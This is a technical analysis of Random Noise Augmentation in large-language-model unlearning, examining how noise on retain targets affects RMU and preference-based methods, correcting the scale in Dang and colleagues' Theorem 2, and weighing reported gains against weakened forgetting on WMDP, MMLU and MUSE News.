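| ν | Length if ν is the variance | Length if ν is the standard deviation |
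|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 3.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.03 | 11.1 | 1.9 |
| 0.09 | 19.2 | 5.8 |

The two readings imply very different amounts of noise. Before unlearning, forget-set representations at this depth are shorter than 6.5, and retain-set ones are presumably similar. Under the variance reading with ν = 0.03, a noisy target typically points about 60 degrees or more away from the clean one, so it contains more noise than signal. Under the other reading, a representation of length 6.5 gets a target only 16 degrees away. Only the second case fits the description "small noise" reasonably well.

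The released code can show whether ν is a variance or a standard deviation. The paper's repository, llmu-robustness, is listed on the research group's GitHub page, RebelsNLU-jaist. If the code multiplies the random draw by √ν, then ν is a variance, and if it multiplies by ν, then ν is a standard deviation. Anyone who reuses the published values should check this first, because at ν = 0.03 confusing the two changes the scale of the noise by a factor of almost six.

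The same code should show whether each token gets its own δ or a whole batch shares one. Independent draws partly cancel when the optimiser averages over the batch, whereas a shared draw moves every target in the same direction and so adds much more noise to each weight update.

The direction of the noise matters as well as its length. The noise spreads evenly over all 4,096 directions, so very little of it lies along any particular one. Even under the variance reading, its component along RMU's vector u has a standard deviation of √0.03, about 0.17. A push of 6.5 along u would be more than 37 standard deviations. If forget-tokens move representations towards c·u, then RNA's noise practically never resembles the disturbance it is meant to guard against.

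### Preference-based methods get a blurred target

The calculation gives a different result for NPO, SimNPO and DPO because the noise passes through the reference model's later layers before reaching the loss. Those layers are nonlinear, so noise that averages to zero at layer 7 can still change the average output.

Let g(z) be the vector of log-probabilities that the later layers compute from z, and let ḡ be the average of g(z_ref + δ) over draws of δ. With the squared-difference retain term,

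$$\mathbb{E}_\delta\lVert \log\pi_\theta - g(z_{\text{ref}}+\delta)\rVert^2 = \lVert\log\pi_\theta-\bar g\rVert^2 + \text{constant}.$$

The effective target is now ḡ, the reference output averaged over a cloud of points around z_ref. For small noise, each entry of ḡ differs from the clean one by approximately

$$\bar g_k - g_k(z_{\text{ref}}) \approx \tfrac{\nu}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}(H_k),$$

where H_k is the matrix of second derivatives of that entry. If the later layers were linear, the correction would be zero and the result would be the same as for RMU.

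When the retain term is the KL divergence from the reference distribution to the trained one, the effective target is the average of the noisy reference model's probabilities. In the opposite direction, the log-probabilities are averaged instead, then converted back to probabilities and rescaled to sum to one. Averaging probabilities usually makes a confident model less confident. Suppose the reference model chooses between two words and gives the first a probability of 88%, which is a log-odds of 2. If noise varies the log-odds around 2 with a standard deviation of 2, the average probability is only about 78%.

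So blurring does occur here, and Dang and colleagues' explanation fits these methods better than RMU. But lower confidence on retain-set text doesn't necessarily make answers more stable. If training shrinks the margins between answer options and the sensitivity of their scores by the same factor, a forget-token flips just as many answers. Blurring helps only if it shrinks sensitivity more than it shrinks margins. This might happen where the reference model's output has sharp local bumps, since averaging over a neighbourhood flattens a narrow bump more than a broad slope.

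The same reasoning applies to noise at other layers, which Dang and colleagues also tried. If RMU compares the two models at layer 7 but the noise enters the reference model at layer 4, layers 5 to 7 distort the noise and RMU's average target becomes slightly blurred. If the noise enters after layer 7, it never reaches RMU's loss, so RNA has no effect.

### Noise on the model's own input

Adding noise during training is an old technique, and its best-known justification concerns inputs. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, analysed a network that receives a noisy input but still has to produce the clean target. Take a network f, an input x, a target y and noise δ ~ 𝒩(0, νI). Expanding f to second order gives

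$$\mathbb{E}_\delta\lVert f(x+\delta)-y\rVert^2 \approx \lVert f(x)-y\rVert^2 + \nu\lVert J\rVert_F^2 + \nu\sum_k\big(f_k(x)-y_k\big)\mathrm{Tr}(H_k).$$

Here J is the Jacobian of f with respect to its input, ‖J‖_F² is the sum of its squared entries, and H_k now holds the second derivatives of output k. The last term averages out once the network fits the data well, because the network's errors then have no systematic direction. The middle term remains and penalises large changes in the output caused by small changes in the input.

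A model with one weight, f(x) = wx, illustrates the contrast with RNA. Adding zero-mean noise with variance ν to the input makes the average loss (wx − y)² + νw², and the second term pushes w toward zero. Adding the same noise to the target makes the average loss (wx − y)² + ν, so the best w doesn't change.

*Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* (Camuto, Willetts and colleagues, 2020) extends the analysis to networks that also receive noise at their hidden layers. Averaging over the noise again produces a penalty on the network's sensitivity, and the penalty favours functions that vary smoothly.

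According to the earlier account of the disturbance, a Jacobian penalty would reduce it. If a forget-token adds a random shift with variance η to each coordinate of z, then to first order the variances of the resulting output changes sum to η‖J‖_F², so halving ‖J‖_F² would halve the disturbance. But RNA's target noise does not add a Jacobian penalty to RMU.

Adding the noise to the trained model at layer 7, where RMU compares the two models, doesn't help either. The loss becomes E‖z + δ − z_ref‖², which again equals the clean loss plus νd. The noise has to enter earlier and pass through trainable layers. If it entered just before layer 5, with a clean target at layer 7, the loss would penalise layers 5 to 7 for amplifying disturbances. This variant would be a useful comparison for RNA because it differs in only one respect and there is a clear theoretical reason to expect it to help.

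Even then, the penalty would apply only on Wikipedia text and only to disturbances in random directions. A virus name disturbs the input in a particular direction, and a model could become less sensitive on average while staying sensitive in that direction.

### A possible route through label noise

Noise in the targets, called label noise in ordinary supervised learning, can affect training indirectly even when the average gradient stays the same. Many settings of the weights may fit the training data equally well, and a noisy gradient keeps the weights moving among them.

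The smallest example has two weights, a and b, and the model's output is their product ab. The target is y, plus fresh noise δ at each step. Every pair with ab = y fits perfectly. Let r = ab − y − δ be the error on one step, and use gradient descent on r² with step size γ. Then

$$a_{\text{new}}^2-b_{\text{new}}^2 = (a^2-b^2)\,(1-4\gamma^2r^2).$$

Without noise, r goes to zero and the imbalance between the weights a and b stays where it was. With noise, r² averages at least ν, so the imbalance keeps shrinking until the two weights have equal size. Of all the perfect solutions, this one makes the output least sensitive to changes in the weights. The noise leads training there without changing the average gradient at any point.

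Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2020) proved a more general version in *Implicit Regularization for Deep Neural Networks Driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck Like Process*. Near solutions that fit the data perfectly, training with fresh label noise drifts towards those where the output's gradient with respect to the weights is small. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (Damian, Ma and Lee, 2021) shows that such training approaches a stationary point of the loss plus a penalty. For small steps, the penalty is roughly proportional to the total curvature of the loss. It gets stronger with more noise or larger steps, and weaker with larger batches.

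RNA for RMU is a form of label noise in which the label is a vector. The theory of label noise could therefore explain a benefit, but several gaps remain. One is that label noise reduces sensitivity to the weights, whereas a forget-token changes the input. The two sensitivities are related. If a layer computes Wx and the output has gradient g with respect to Wx, the sensitivity to W has size ‖g‖·‖x‖ and the sensitivity to x is at most ‖g‖·‖W‖. Making g smaller therefore helps with both, provided W doesn't grow to compensate. But training could also reduce the sensitivity to W by shrinking x, which does nothing to reduce the sensitivity to x.

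The effect is also typically slow, and RNA's runs are short. In the two-weight example with γ = 0.01 and ν = 0.03, the imbalance shrinks by only about 0.6% over 500 steps, though this figure doesn't carry over to a large network, which has different step sizes and scales. The theorems also concern plain stochastic gradient descent on a loss the model can fit perfectly, whereas unlearning uses AdamW and includes a forget term that keeps pulling the model away from a perfect fit on the retain-set.

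### A possible route through smaller steps

A more mundane explanation comes from AdamW, which divides each weight's update by the root mean square of that weight's recent gradients. Zero-mean noise raises this divisor without raising the average gradient, so training moves more slowly in every direction, including toward forgetting. If the noise in a weight's gradient is three times as large as a steady signal, progress falls to 1/√10, or about 32%, of the noise-free rate.

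A rough estimate suggests that RNA's noise is stronger than the forget signal at the start of training. Li and colleagues' loss for RMU gives the forget term a weight of 1, and the usual retain weight is 1,200. A forget-set token starts at most about 13 from its target, since its own length is under 6.5 and the target's is 6.5. For a retain-set token at ν = 0.03, the noise contributes 1,200 × 11.1 under the variance reading. Averaging over a batch of, say, 2,000 tokens with independent draws divides this by about 45, which leaves roughly 300. The noise would then be over twenty times as strong as the forget signal, even if every forget-set token pulled the weights in the same direction. Under the standard-deviation reading, it would be about four times as strong.

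The real slowdown must be smaller than these ratios, because plain RMU also has a lot of gradient noise once the retain-set representations start to drift. It multiplies those errors by 1,200 too. But some slowdown seems likely, and it would weaken unlearning. Weaker unlearning alone improves retain-robustness, as the experiments with a smaller c showed.

A developer could easily check this possibility by running the same unlearning method without noise, but with a lower learning rate or fewer steps, and choosing the run whose WMDP score matches the RNA model's. If the two models did equally well on perturbed MMLU, RNA would have no advantage over these simpler changes. If the RNA model did better, the noise would be having some other effect.

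### Where the benefit has to appear

Because training updates only layers 5 to 7, the layers above them are identical in the reference model, the plain unlearned model and the model trained with RNA. Those layers receive all their information about a question from layer 7, so if two of these models had the same layer-7 representations for every token, they would give the same answer. Any gain from RNA must therefore appear as a difference in the layer-7 representations.

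A direct measurement would use pairs of MMLU questions, one original (x) and one with a forget-token in a wrong option (x^per). For every token after the inserted word, compute

$$e = \big[z_\theta(x^{\text{per}})-z_\theta(x)\big] - \big[z_{\text{ref}}(x^{\text{per}})-z_{\text{ref}}(x)\big].$$

The first bracket is the shift that the forget-token causes in the unlearned model's representation, and the second is the shift it causes in the original model's. Subtracting removes the ordinary effect of changing a word, so e is the part of the shift that unlearning added.

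If RNA weakens the trigger, e should be shorter in models trained with it. For RMU, the component of e along u should shrink most, since RMU moves the representations of forget-set text in that direction. For preference-based methods, the average shift of these representations during unlearning could replace u.

It's also possible that e stays the same length but affects the answer less. Since the later layers are frozen, RNA could lower their sensitivity only by moving the representations to where these layers respond less. The lower sensitivity would appear in the Jacobian of the answer scores, computed at each model's own layer-7 representations.

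### What "model-agnostic" means

The first version of the paper, *Improving the Robustness of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025), described RNA as "model and method agnostic", though its argument covered only representation misdirection. The later version also applies RNA to preference-based methods. The original phrase is a fair description of the procedure, because RNA doesn't depend on how a model builds its representations or on which forget loss the developer picks.

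Random Noise Augmentation (RNA) needs a retain term that compares the model with a frozen reference copy. Some unlearning methods instead protect general abilities by training the model to predict the next word of ordinary text. These methods have no reference representation to add noise to, so a developer would have to change the retain term before using RNA.

The value of ν transfers less well than the procedure, with the best value ranging from 0.003 to 0.09 across the experiments. This variation is to be expected. Representation vectors differ in length between models and layers, so the same ν can disturb one slightly and overwhelm another. The effect of ν also depends on the loss. In RMU, ν sets only the randomness of the gradient, while in NPO it also determines how much the reference model's output is blurred.

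Scaling the noise with the representation might avoid part of this variation. Adaptive RMU solved a similar problem with the fixed coefficient c by scaling the target's length with that of the reference representation. RNA could similarly give each coordinate of the noise a standard deviation of κ‖z_ref‖/√d, so that the noise is always about κ times as long as the representation it disturbs. A developer would still have to choose κ, but a value that worked on one model would be a more sensible starting point for the next.

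## What the robustness theorem for Random Noise Augmentation proves

Dang and colleagues present RNA as a method with a theoretical guarantee, Theorem 2 of their 2026 paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. The theorem gives the probability that noise reverses the effect of a forget-token on the model's loss, so that a token that would have raised the loss lowers it instead.

The printed formula contains a small, easily corrected algebra error. More seriously, reversing the sign of a loss change does little to protect an answer. The theorem also assumes that the finished model contains noise, but under RNA it has none.

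### The symbols and the two assumptions

Take a harmless question whose representation at some layer of the unlearned model is z. The later layers turn z into an answer, and ℓ(z) is the loss on the correct answer, which is low when the model gives that answer a high probability. The proof uses these quantities:

- g is the gradient of ℓ at z, a vector whose entries are the rates at which the loss responds to each coordinate of z.
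- ε is the shift that a forget-token causes, so the question with the token has the representation z^per = z + ε.
- g_per is the gradient of ℓ at z^per.
- r = ‖g_per‖/‖g‖ compares the lengths of the two gradients.

Assumption 1, which Theorem 1 relies on, is that ε is small and follows 𝒩(0, ηI). Assumption 2 is that the model trained with RNA represents the original question as z + δ₁ and the question with the forget-token as z^per + δ₂. The noise vectors δ₁ and δ₂ both follow 𝒩(0, νI) and are independent of each other and of ε.

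### The derivation

Without RNA, the forget-token changes the loss by

$$D = \ell(z+\varepsilon)-\ell(z) \approx g\cdot\varepsilon .$$

This is a first-order approximation. Since ε is Gaussian with variance η in every coordinate, D is Gaussian with mean zero and variance η‖g‖².

With RNA, the change in the loss is

$$D' = \ell(z^{\text{per}}+\delta_2)-\ell(z+\delta_1).$$

Expanding each loss around its noise-free point gives ℓ(z^per) + g_per·δ₂ for the question with the token and ℓ(z) + g·δ₁ for the original. Subtracting them leaves

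$$D' \approx g\cdot\varepsilon + g_{\text{per}}\cdot\delta_2 - g\cdot\delta_1 .$$

The noise has reversed the sign of the loss change whenever D′/D is negative. Dividing by D gives

$$\frac{D'}{D} \approx 1 + C, \qquad C = \frac{g_{\text{per}}\cdot\delta_2 - g\cdot\delta_1}{g\cdot\varepsilon}.$$

The two noise terms in the numerator are independent Gaussians, with variances ν‖g_per‖² and ν‖g‖². Variances of independent variables add, so the numerator has variance ν(‖g‖² + ‖g_per‖²). The denominator has variance η‖g‖². (Strictly, g_per depends on ε, but the proof treats its length as fixed.)

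The ratio of two independent Gaussians with mean zero follows a Cauchy distribution. It looks like a bell curve but has such heavy tails that it has no mean or variance, because the denominator is sometimes very close to zero. Its width depends on a single number, the scale s, which is the numerator's standard deviation divided by the denominator's:

$$s = \frac{\sqrt{\nu\,(\lVert g\rVert^2+\lVert g_{\text{per}}\rVert^2)}}{\sqrt{\eta}\,\lVert g\rVert} = \sqrt{\frac{\nu}{\eta}}\,\sqrt{1+r^2}.$$

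A Cauchy variable with scale s falls below a value t with probability ½ + arctan(t/s)/π. The sign flips when C is below −1, which gives

$$P(\text{flip}) = \frac12 - \frac1\pi\arctan\!\left(\frac1s\right).$$

This is Theorem 2, apart from the scale. The paper prints s = √(ν/η)·(1 + r).

### Correcting the scale

The printed factor 1 + r adds the standard deviations of the two noise terms, but because the terms are independent, their variances should be added instead. For example, independent errors with standard deviations of 3 and 4 have a combined standard deviation of 5, while adding the standard deviations would give 7. The factor 1 + r would be right only if both terms always moved the loss change in the same direction, which contradicts their independence.

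The case r = 1 is the natural one to compute because a first-order expansion treats the loss as linear between z and z^per, which makes the two gradients equal. The correct factor is then √2, whereas the printed one is 2. The table also gives the standard deviation of the loss change as a multiple of its value without the added noise.

| ν/η | Flip probability, corrected | Flip probability, as printed | Typical size of the loss change |
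|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 3.0 |
| 16 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 14.2 |

The error raises the probability by at most about 5.5 percentage points and doesn't change the shape of the curve. Anyone citing the theorem should use the corrected scale, but the case against the guarantee doesn't depend on the correction.

An earlier theorem has almost the same form and supports the correction to Theorem 2. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Nguyen, Lao and colleagues, 2023) studied image classifiers that add noise to a hidden layer every time they run. Its formula also contains an arctangent, with 2ν under the square root. If the attack and the defence act at the same layer, the formula's scale is √2 times the square root of the ratio of the two variances,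 which agrees with the corrected Theorem 2 at r = 1.

### Why a sign flip helps against an attacker

In the setting that Nguyen and colleagues studied, flipping a sign helps defend the classifier. The attacker can't see inside the classifier and searches for a misleading image by trial and error. At each step, the attacker tries a small random change, compares the classifier's scores before and after, and keeps the change if it brings the image closer to being misclassified. When noise reverses the sign of that comparison, the attacker discards a change that helps the attack or keeps one that hurts it.

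A flip probability of one half is then the best possible defence against such an attacker, because the comparison no longer contains any information. The researchers tested the defence by attacking VGG19, an image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 dataset with a search method called SignHunt. After 1,000 queries, the undefended model classified 3.2% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 43.2% for the model with noise in its hidden layers. The noise reduced accuracy on ordinary images from 96.3% to 94.9%.

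This protection depends on fresh noise at every query, and even then an attacker can average some of it away. With 10,000 queries, the usual attack left the defended model's accuracy at 42.4%, while averaging ten outputs at each step left it at 17.0%.

The noise also makes images that fool the model harder to find, but it doesn't make them harmless. Nguyen and colleagues assume that the noise leaves the model's average output unchanged, so an image that fools the original model also fools the noisy one on average. Disrupting a search wouldn't help when someone asks about Botox and migraines, because they aren't searching for anything and the forget-token is already in their question.

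### Why a sign flip does not protect an answer

The formula doesn't support the phrase "with high probability," which Dang and colleagues use for their result. The arctangent of a positive number is positive, so the flip probability is always below one half, however large ν becomes. At ν = η, the sign stays the same about 70% of the time.

The limit is one half because the correlation between D and D′, which is 1/√(1 + s²), approaches zero as ν grows. At r = 1, it is 0.58 when ν = η and 0.33 when ν = 4η. Once the two loss changes are almost unrelated, their signs differ about half the time. The theorem therefore describes how much noise weakens the relation between the old loss change and the new one.

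The noise also turns helpful changes into harmful ones as often as it does the reverse. Under Assumption 1, the forget-token's effect on the loss has mean zero, so it raises the loss as often as it lowers it. D′ also has mean zero, and the chance that the forget-token raises the loss is one half with or without the noise.

Flips are most likely when the token hardly affects the loss, so they do not mainly prevent the worst cases. The Cauchy calculation averages over all possible shifts ε, but a given token in a given question causes one specific shift. Suppose that shift raises the loss by k standard deviations of D. At r = 1 and ν = η, the noise reverses the sign with probability Φ(−k/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability is 36% for a shift of half a standard deviation, 8% for two standard deviations and under 2% for three.

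A flip also gives no information about size. If a forget-token raises the loss by 0.1 and added noise turns this into a fall of 5, the theorem counts a flip, though the model's behaviour has become much less stable. The variances already computed show that such growth is typical:

$$\operatorname{Var}(D)=\eta\lVert g\rVert^2, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(D')=\eta\lVert g\rVert^2+\nu\big(\lVert g\rVert^2+\lVert g_{\text{per}}\rVert^2\big).$$

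The added term is positive whenever ν is above zero. At r = 1, the variance is three times as large as without noise when ν = η, and nine times as large when ν = 4η. The noise increases the absolute size of the loss change about 70% of the time at ν = η and 80% at ν = 4η. So under the theorem's assumptions, noise makes the model more sensitive to a forget-token, at least as measured by the spread of the loss change.

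The same happens to the answers. Suppose a question has two plausible options, and the forget-token's shift alone changes the gap between their scores with a standard deviation equal to the correct option's margin. The model then switches to the wrong option in 16% of cases, as computed for Theorem 1. Under Assumption 2, the total shift for the question with the forget-token is ε + δ₂, with variance η + ν in each coordinate, which raises the error rate to 24% at ν = η and 33% at ν = 4η. Without the forget-token, the model would still make mistakes in 16% and 31% of cases respectively, because the noise δ₁ affects the original question too.

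Nguyen and colleagues' analysis includes the harm that noise does to correct answers, for which Theorem 2 has no term. Using the same first-order approximation, they find that a correct answer survives only if its margin divided by the length of the gradient is large enough relative to the noise. They then compare defences at noise levels that reduce accuracy on ordinary images by about the same amount.

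### The noise is missing from the finished model

All these calculations rely on Assumption 2, but it doesn't describe a model trained with RNA. RNA adds noise only during training, so the finished model has neither δ₁ for the original question nor δ₂ for the altered one.

Letting δ stand for whatever deviation the noisy training leaves in the weights would probably not save the assumption when the two questions are nearly identical. The deviation varies randomly from one training run to the next, but the same trained model answers both questions, so the deviation probably shifts their representations in nearly the same way.

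In the extreme case, both representations contain the same leftover shift δ. The change in the loss is then

$$D' \approx g\cdot\varepsilon + (g_{\text{per}}-g)\cdot\delta ,$$

and the Cauchy scale becomes √(ν′/η)·‖g_per − g‖/‖g‖, where ν′ is the variance of the leftover shift. If the two gradients are equal, the noise cancels and the sign never flips.

The effect can be tiny even when the gradients are unequal. In the earlier toy case of a single weight trained on noisy targets, about 1% of the noise variance remained in the weight. Suppose the same fraction remains here, with ν = η, and the difference between the gradients is a tenth as long as g. The scale is then 0.01 and the flip probability is 0.3%, compared with 30% under Assumption 2.

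A real model's deviation could still differ between a question with a virus name and one without. If RNA weakens the link between the name and the forgetting behaviour, there must be such a difference, and it must oppose the shift that the virus name causes. Assumption 2 makes δ₁ and δ₂ independent of ε, which rules out this opposition and so excludes the mechanism that would make RNA useful.

Assumption 2 would fit a model that adds fresh noise at layer 7 whenever it answers a question. That is a different method, and researchers can prove certificates for it by other means.

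### The formula and the measured curve

Dang and colleagues predict from the formula that a larger ν relative to η gives a higher flip probability, which they treat as greater robustness, and that the gains shrink as ν grows because the arctangent is bounded. Nguyen and colleagues note the same saturation for their defence. With the corrected scale at r = 1, raising ν from zero to η adds 30 percentage points to the flip probability, from η to 4η adds 9, and from 4η to 16η adds 5.

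The experiments partly agree with this. As ν rises from zero, accuracy on perturbed MMLU improves and then levels off. At large ν, however, accuracy falls while the formula's flip probability keeps rising towards one half, so the formula can't identify a best noise scale.

The early rise is also weak evidence for the theorem, because many interventions help more as they get stronger and then level off, whatever the mechanism. The theorem also doesn't show how flip probability translates into accuracy. The error rates calculated above from its assumptions imply that any amount of noise makes correct answers less stable. Yet RNA raises accuracy on perturbed MMLU, so its benefit probably comes from something the theorem leaves out.

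The decline at large ν is easier to understand from the training procedure. The retain target is meant to preserve the model's original representations of ordinary text, and a very noisy target does this poorly over 500 training steps. Theorem 2 can't include this effect because it doesn't model training.

Testing the formula more closely would require a value for η. Suppose, for illustration, that a forget-token shifts a representation by a length of 6.5, the length of RMU's usual target, and that the shift is spread evenly over Zephyr-7B's 4,096 coordinates. Then η is about 0.010. At ν = 0.03 and r = 1, the flip probability is 37% if ν is the variance of the noise, but 13% if the code uses ν as the standard deviation. The ambiguity over ν therefore affects the theory's predictions as well as the training recipe. The value of η also varies from token to token, so even careful measurement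 would give a range of curves.

### What a bound on disruption would have to state

A useful guarantee would limit how often, or how far, a forget-token changes the finished model's answer. One version could build on the fact that RNA leaves the layers above layer 7 untouched. Suppose that, for a stated set of questions and forget-tokens, inserting the token shifts the layer-7 representations by at most ρ in total. Suppose also that the gap between the scores of any two answer options changes by at most K per unit of shift. Then a correct answer with margin m survives whenever

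$$m > K\rho .$$

A proof that RNA helps would have to show that ρ or K is smaller for a model trained with RNA than for one trained without noise. Theorem 2 does not show this, because it takes η and the gradients as given and adds noise on top of them. Proving that K is small enough may also be difficult, since worst-case bounds for deep networks tend to be very loose.

A bound could be probabilistic instead, but it would have to state what is random, because guaranteeing that 95 per cent of questions keep their answer is different from guaranteeing that 95 per cent of training runs produce a robust model. If the shift may have a consistent direction, as RMU's objective suggests, the bound also has to allow the shift's mean to be nonzero.

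Developers can get a modest guarantee of this kind by testing. After training, they could draw 10,000 independent pairs of a harmless question and a forget-token, use none of them to choose ν, and count how often the token turns a correct answer into a wrong one. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, the measured rate would be within 1.4 percentage points of the true rate with at least 95% confidence. This guarantee doesn't assume Gaussian shifts or small noise, but it covers only questions and tokens drawn in the same way.

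The robustness result should come with a measure of forgetting on the same model, because a model that had unlearned nothing would easily pass. A bound on disruption would not provide certified forgetting, a separate guarantee that limits how much deleted training data can still influence a model.

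## Measured gains and their price in forgetting

In its main test, on Zephyr-7B, Random Noise Augmentation restores much of the accuracy that an unlearned model loses because of forget-tokens, and the available scores on hazardous questions barely change. Forgetting weakens more on other models. On a benchmark of news articles, the noise restored more of the removed knowledge than of the harmless knowledge it was supposed to protect.

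### Results on Zephyr-7B

Dang and colleagues applied each unlearning method with and without RNA and compared the models on perturbed MMLU, where a forget-token replaces one wrong answer. Three of the methods show the range of outcomes:

| Method | Without noise | With RNA | Gain in points | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 47.3 | 52.3 | 5.0 | 40% |
| Adaptive RMU | 43.3 | 56.6 | 13.3 | 81% |
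| NPO+KL | 29.4 | 48.0 | 18.6 | 61% |

The last column divides the gain by the accuracy gap between the unlearned model and the original Zephyr-7B, which scores 59.8% on this test. The recovery rates in the paper's text don't all match its table of accuracies, so it's safer to work from the accuracies. Using the original model's 58.4% on ordinary MMLU as the target would raise the recovery shares to 45%, 88% and 64%, but that would overstate RNA's recovery because the swapped-in option makes the questions slightly easier.

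Measured forgetting was slightly worse with noise, as RMU's score on WMDP rose from 28.2% to 29.8% and NPO+KL's rose from 27.2% to 27.7%. If these scores cover the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions, chance could easily produce differences of about a point, so neither rise is clear evidence that the noise restored knowledge. The gains on perturbed MMLU are much too large to attribute to chance, and that test has over four times as many questions.

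NPO+KL gains the most of the three, but it starts so low that noise only raises it to about the level of RMU without noise. Changing the retain term produces much of the same gain without noise, since switching from NPO+KL to NPO+MSE adds 13.8 points. A fair comparison of the two changes would also require equal WMDP scores. Still, a developer using NPO should probably try the MSE retain term before searching for a noise scale.

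The difference between RMU and Adaptive RMU is harder to explain. They share a retain term and differ only in how far they push the representations of hazardous text. Without noise, forget-tokens hurt Adaptive RMU more than RMU, but with noise Adaptive RMU scores more than four points higher. Neither the blurred-boundary explanation nor the robustness theorem predicts this reversal. It may come from the choice of ν or from chance, since each training run draws its own random target vector.

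Dang and colleagues choose ν by grid search, so chance can inflate the measured gain. If RNA had no effect and repeated runs of the same method varied with a standard deviation of two points, the best of ten runs would still beat the average run by about three points. If they used the same questions to select ν and to measure the gain, this effect could account for a good part of RMU's five points, but not plausibly for NPO+KL's 18.6. Choosing ν on half of the questions and reporting the gain on the other half would reduce the problem, and repeating the runs with several random seeds would show how much they vary.

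### Weight decay and dropout

RNA should also outperform simpler ways of making a model less fragile. Dang and colleagues compared it with two standard methods. *Weight decay* shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each training step. *Dropout* switches off a random selection of activations during training, so the model can't rely too heavily on any one of them.

RNA doesn't always give the best retain-robustness. For SimNPO+KL, standard regularisation did better than noise in the reference model. But for NPO+MSE, dropout undid the forgetting, so any gain in retain-robustness was useless, since the model was already robust before unlearning.

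Dropout is the more informative comparison, because it is also a form of random noise but enters the model being trained. In the usual version, each activation x becomes zero with probability p and otherwise grows to x/(1 − p). The average stays at x, and the variance is

$$x^2\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With p = 0.1, the standard deviation is a third of the activation's size. The noise therefore scales with the representation, whereas a fixed ν can be negligible in one model and overwhelming in another. Because the noise passes through layers that are still being trained, it can also penalise those layers for reacting strongly to small disturbances. RNA's noise can't do this for RMU because it leaves RMU's average target unchanged.

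The failure with NPO+MSE may come from the retain term. Dropout disturbs the log-probability of every word in the vocabulary, and the squared difference weights all those errors equally. The retain term could then grow large enough to outweigh the forget term. If that is the cause, a smaller dropout rate or a smaller retain weight might fix it, so the failure doesn't rule out dropout as a remedy.

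Weight decay probably had very little effect unless its setting was unusually strong. With a learning rate of 0.00005 and a decay coefficient of 0.01, both common in fine-tuning, 500 steps shrink a weight by about 0.025%. A change that small seems unlikely to affect a model's reaction to virus names. At settings like these, a difference between runs with and without weight decay would roughly indicate how much the results vary by chance.

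### Longer insertions

RNA improved RMU in other tests, but Dang and colleagues found no benefit from adding it in the tests that insert phrases of two to sixteen tokens.

This result is evidence against two explanations of RMU's five-point gain on the standard test. If noise weakened the link between forget-tokens and the forgetting behaviour, it should help with several forget-tokens as well as with one. If noise only slowed training and left the model less thoroughly unlearned, the model should also do better at every length. The gain may therefore depend on the particular tokens in the standard test, or on a favourable run.

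Longer insertions are also more realistic, because someone asking a harmless question about a virus is likely to use several technical terms and perhaps paste in a sentence from a paper.

### Other models

Plain RMU does much worse on perturbed MMLU with Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B than with Zephyr-7B, so RNA has more lost accuracy to recover on those two models. RNA also weakens forgetting more on them, raising WMDP scores by up to 5.3 points.

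A multiple-choice score understates such a change because it includes lucky guesses. A model that knows the answers to a fraction k of the questions and guesses the rest scores about k + (1 − k)/4, so knowing the answers to another 1% of the questions raises its score by only 0.75 points. By this estimate, a rise of 5.3 points means the model knows the answers to an additional 7% or so of the hazardous questions. RMU's rise of 1.6 points on Zephyr-7B corresponds to about 2%.

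In their abstract, Dang and colleagues describe RNA as "preserving forget and retain performances". That is a reasonable summary of the RMU and NPO+KL results on Zephyr-7B, but 5.3 points is a real loss for a method meant to remove dangerous knowledge. All three models are small by current standards, with seven or eight billion weights, and nearly all the tests use WMDP. A developer with a larger model would have to measure both the gain and the loss again.

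### The trade-off on news articles

The trade-off is clearest on MUSE News, a benchmark built from BBC articles. Dang and colleagues scored answers about both the forgotten and the retained articles. In the perturbed version, they again put forget-set material before each harmless question.

At a mild setting, RMU removes hardly anything from this benchmark, so there is little damage for RNA to repair. With the much larger coefficient c = 150, RMU forgets the articles but also ruins the model's answers to harmless questions. Adding noise to this over-unlearned model changes both scores:

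| RMU with c = 150 | Without noise | With RNA |
|---|---|---|
| Retained knowledge, perturbed (higher is better) | 18.7 | 45.3 |
| Forgotten knowledge (lower is better) | 13.7 | 53.9 |

As the first row shows, RNA raises the score on perturbed questions about retained articles by 26.6 points, recovering 80% of the loss from the original model's 51.8. But it raises the score on forgotten articles by 40.2 points. The model with noise even scores higher on the articles it was supposed to forget than on the perturbed questions about the articles it was supposed to keep.

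The trade-off was much better on Zephyr-7B with WMDP, where RMU lost about a third of a point in forgetting for each point it gained on perturbed MMLU, and NPO+KL lost about 0.03. On MUSE News, the loss was 1.5 points for each point gained. The benchmarks use different scales, so the comparison is rough, but the scales can't easily explain such a wide gap.

The obvious interpretation is that noise partly cancelled the unlearning, which lowering c would also do. Comparing one model with noise to one without isn't enough to show that RNA helps on this benchmark. That would require running plain RMU at many values of c between the mild setting and 150, plotting retained against forgotten knowledge, and checking whether the model with noise lies above the resulting curve.

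An experiment in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* gives a deeper reason to expect a trade-off for RMU. After making a model unlearn the Challenger disaster, the researchers asked about the same facts in three ways. A direct question includes the name, such as "How many seconds after liftoff did the Challenger break apart?" A reverse question gives the fact and asks for the name. An indirect question replaces the name with a description, such as "the disaster of January 1986".

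After RMU, the model revealed only 4% of the facts when asked directly. The share rose to 80% when the researchers added indirect questions and counted a fact as known if the model revealed it in answer to either kind. With reverse questions, it was 100%. RMU had therefore suppressed the answers mainly when the question named the shuttle. The name could also disrupt answers unrelated to the disaster. When asked which letter in "Challenger" is the first to repeat, the RMU model produced gibberish.

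If RMU's forgetting depends this heavily on a name, weakening the model's reaction to the name also weakens the forgetting. A remedy would have to make the reaction depend on context, so that the model still withholds facts about the disaster but can count the letters in "Challenger". Noise that spreads evenly in all directions contains no information for distinguishing these contexts.

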